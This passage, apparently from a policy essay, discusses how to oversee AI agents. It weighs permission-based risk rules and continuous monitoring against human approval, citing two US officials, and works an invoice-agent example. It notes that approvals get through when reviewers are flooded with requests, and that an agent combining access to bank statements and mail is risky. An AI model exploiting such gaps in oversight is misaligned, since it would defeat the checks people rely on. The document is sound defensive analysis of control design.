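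The rule could miss dangerous combinations of routine permissions, such as reading bank statements and sending mail. People may also misjudge which agents are high-risk, as the PocketOS case suggests, so the rule would have to depend on what an agent can access, not on how important its task seems.

Many proposals rely on human approval for high-consequence actions, but US officials disagree about how much of it is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, told a Washington conference on 21 October 2026 that a human "has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contractor help. He would rely on restricted privileges and continuous monitoring, with agents reporting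 back to employees, and said he wouldn't want to give an agent his own privileges.

If the invoice agent makes 200 tool calls in a morning and the clerk takes 20 seconds to review each, she spends more than an hour on approvals, mostly for requests to read things. Reviewing only the 30 payments it drafts would take her ten minutes. CCIA similarly wants human approval for financial transfers and system changes but not for routine work. Rojas's position is more realistic for routine steps, especially since people who see too many requests tend to approve dangerous ones. Phogat's is more convincing for irreversible actions, because permissions and monitoring can't establish whether the company owes a payment that the agent is allowed to make.
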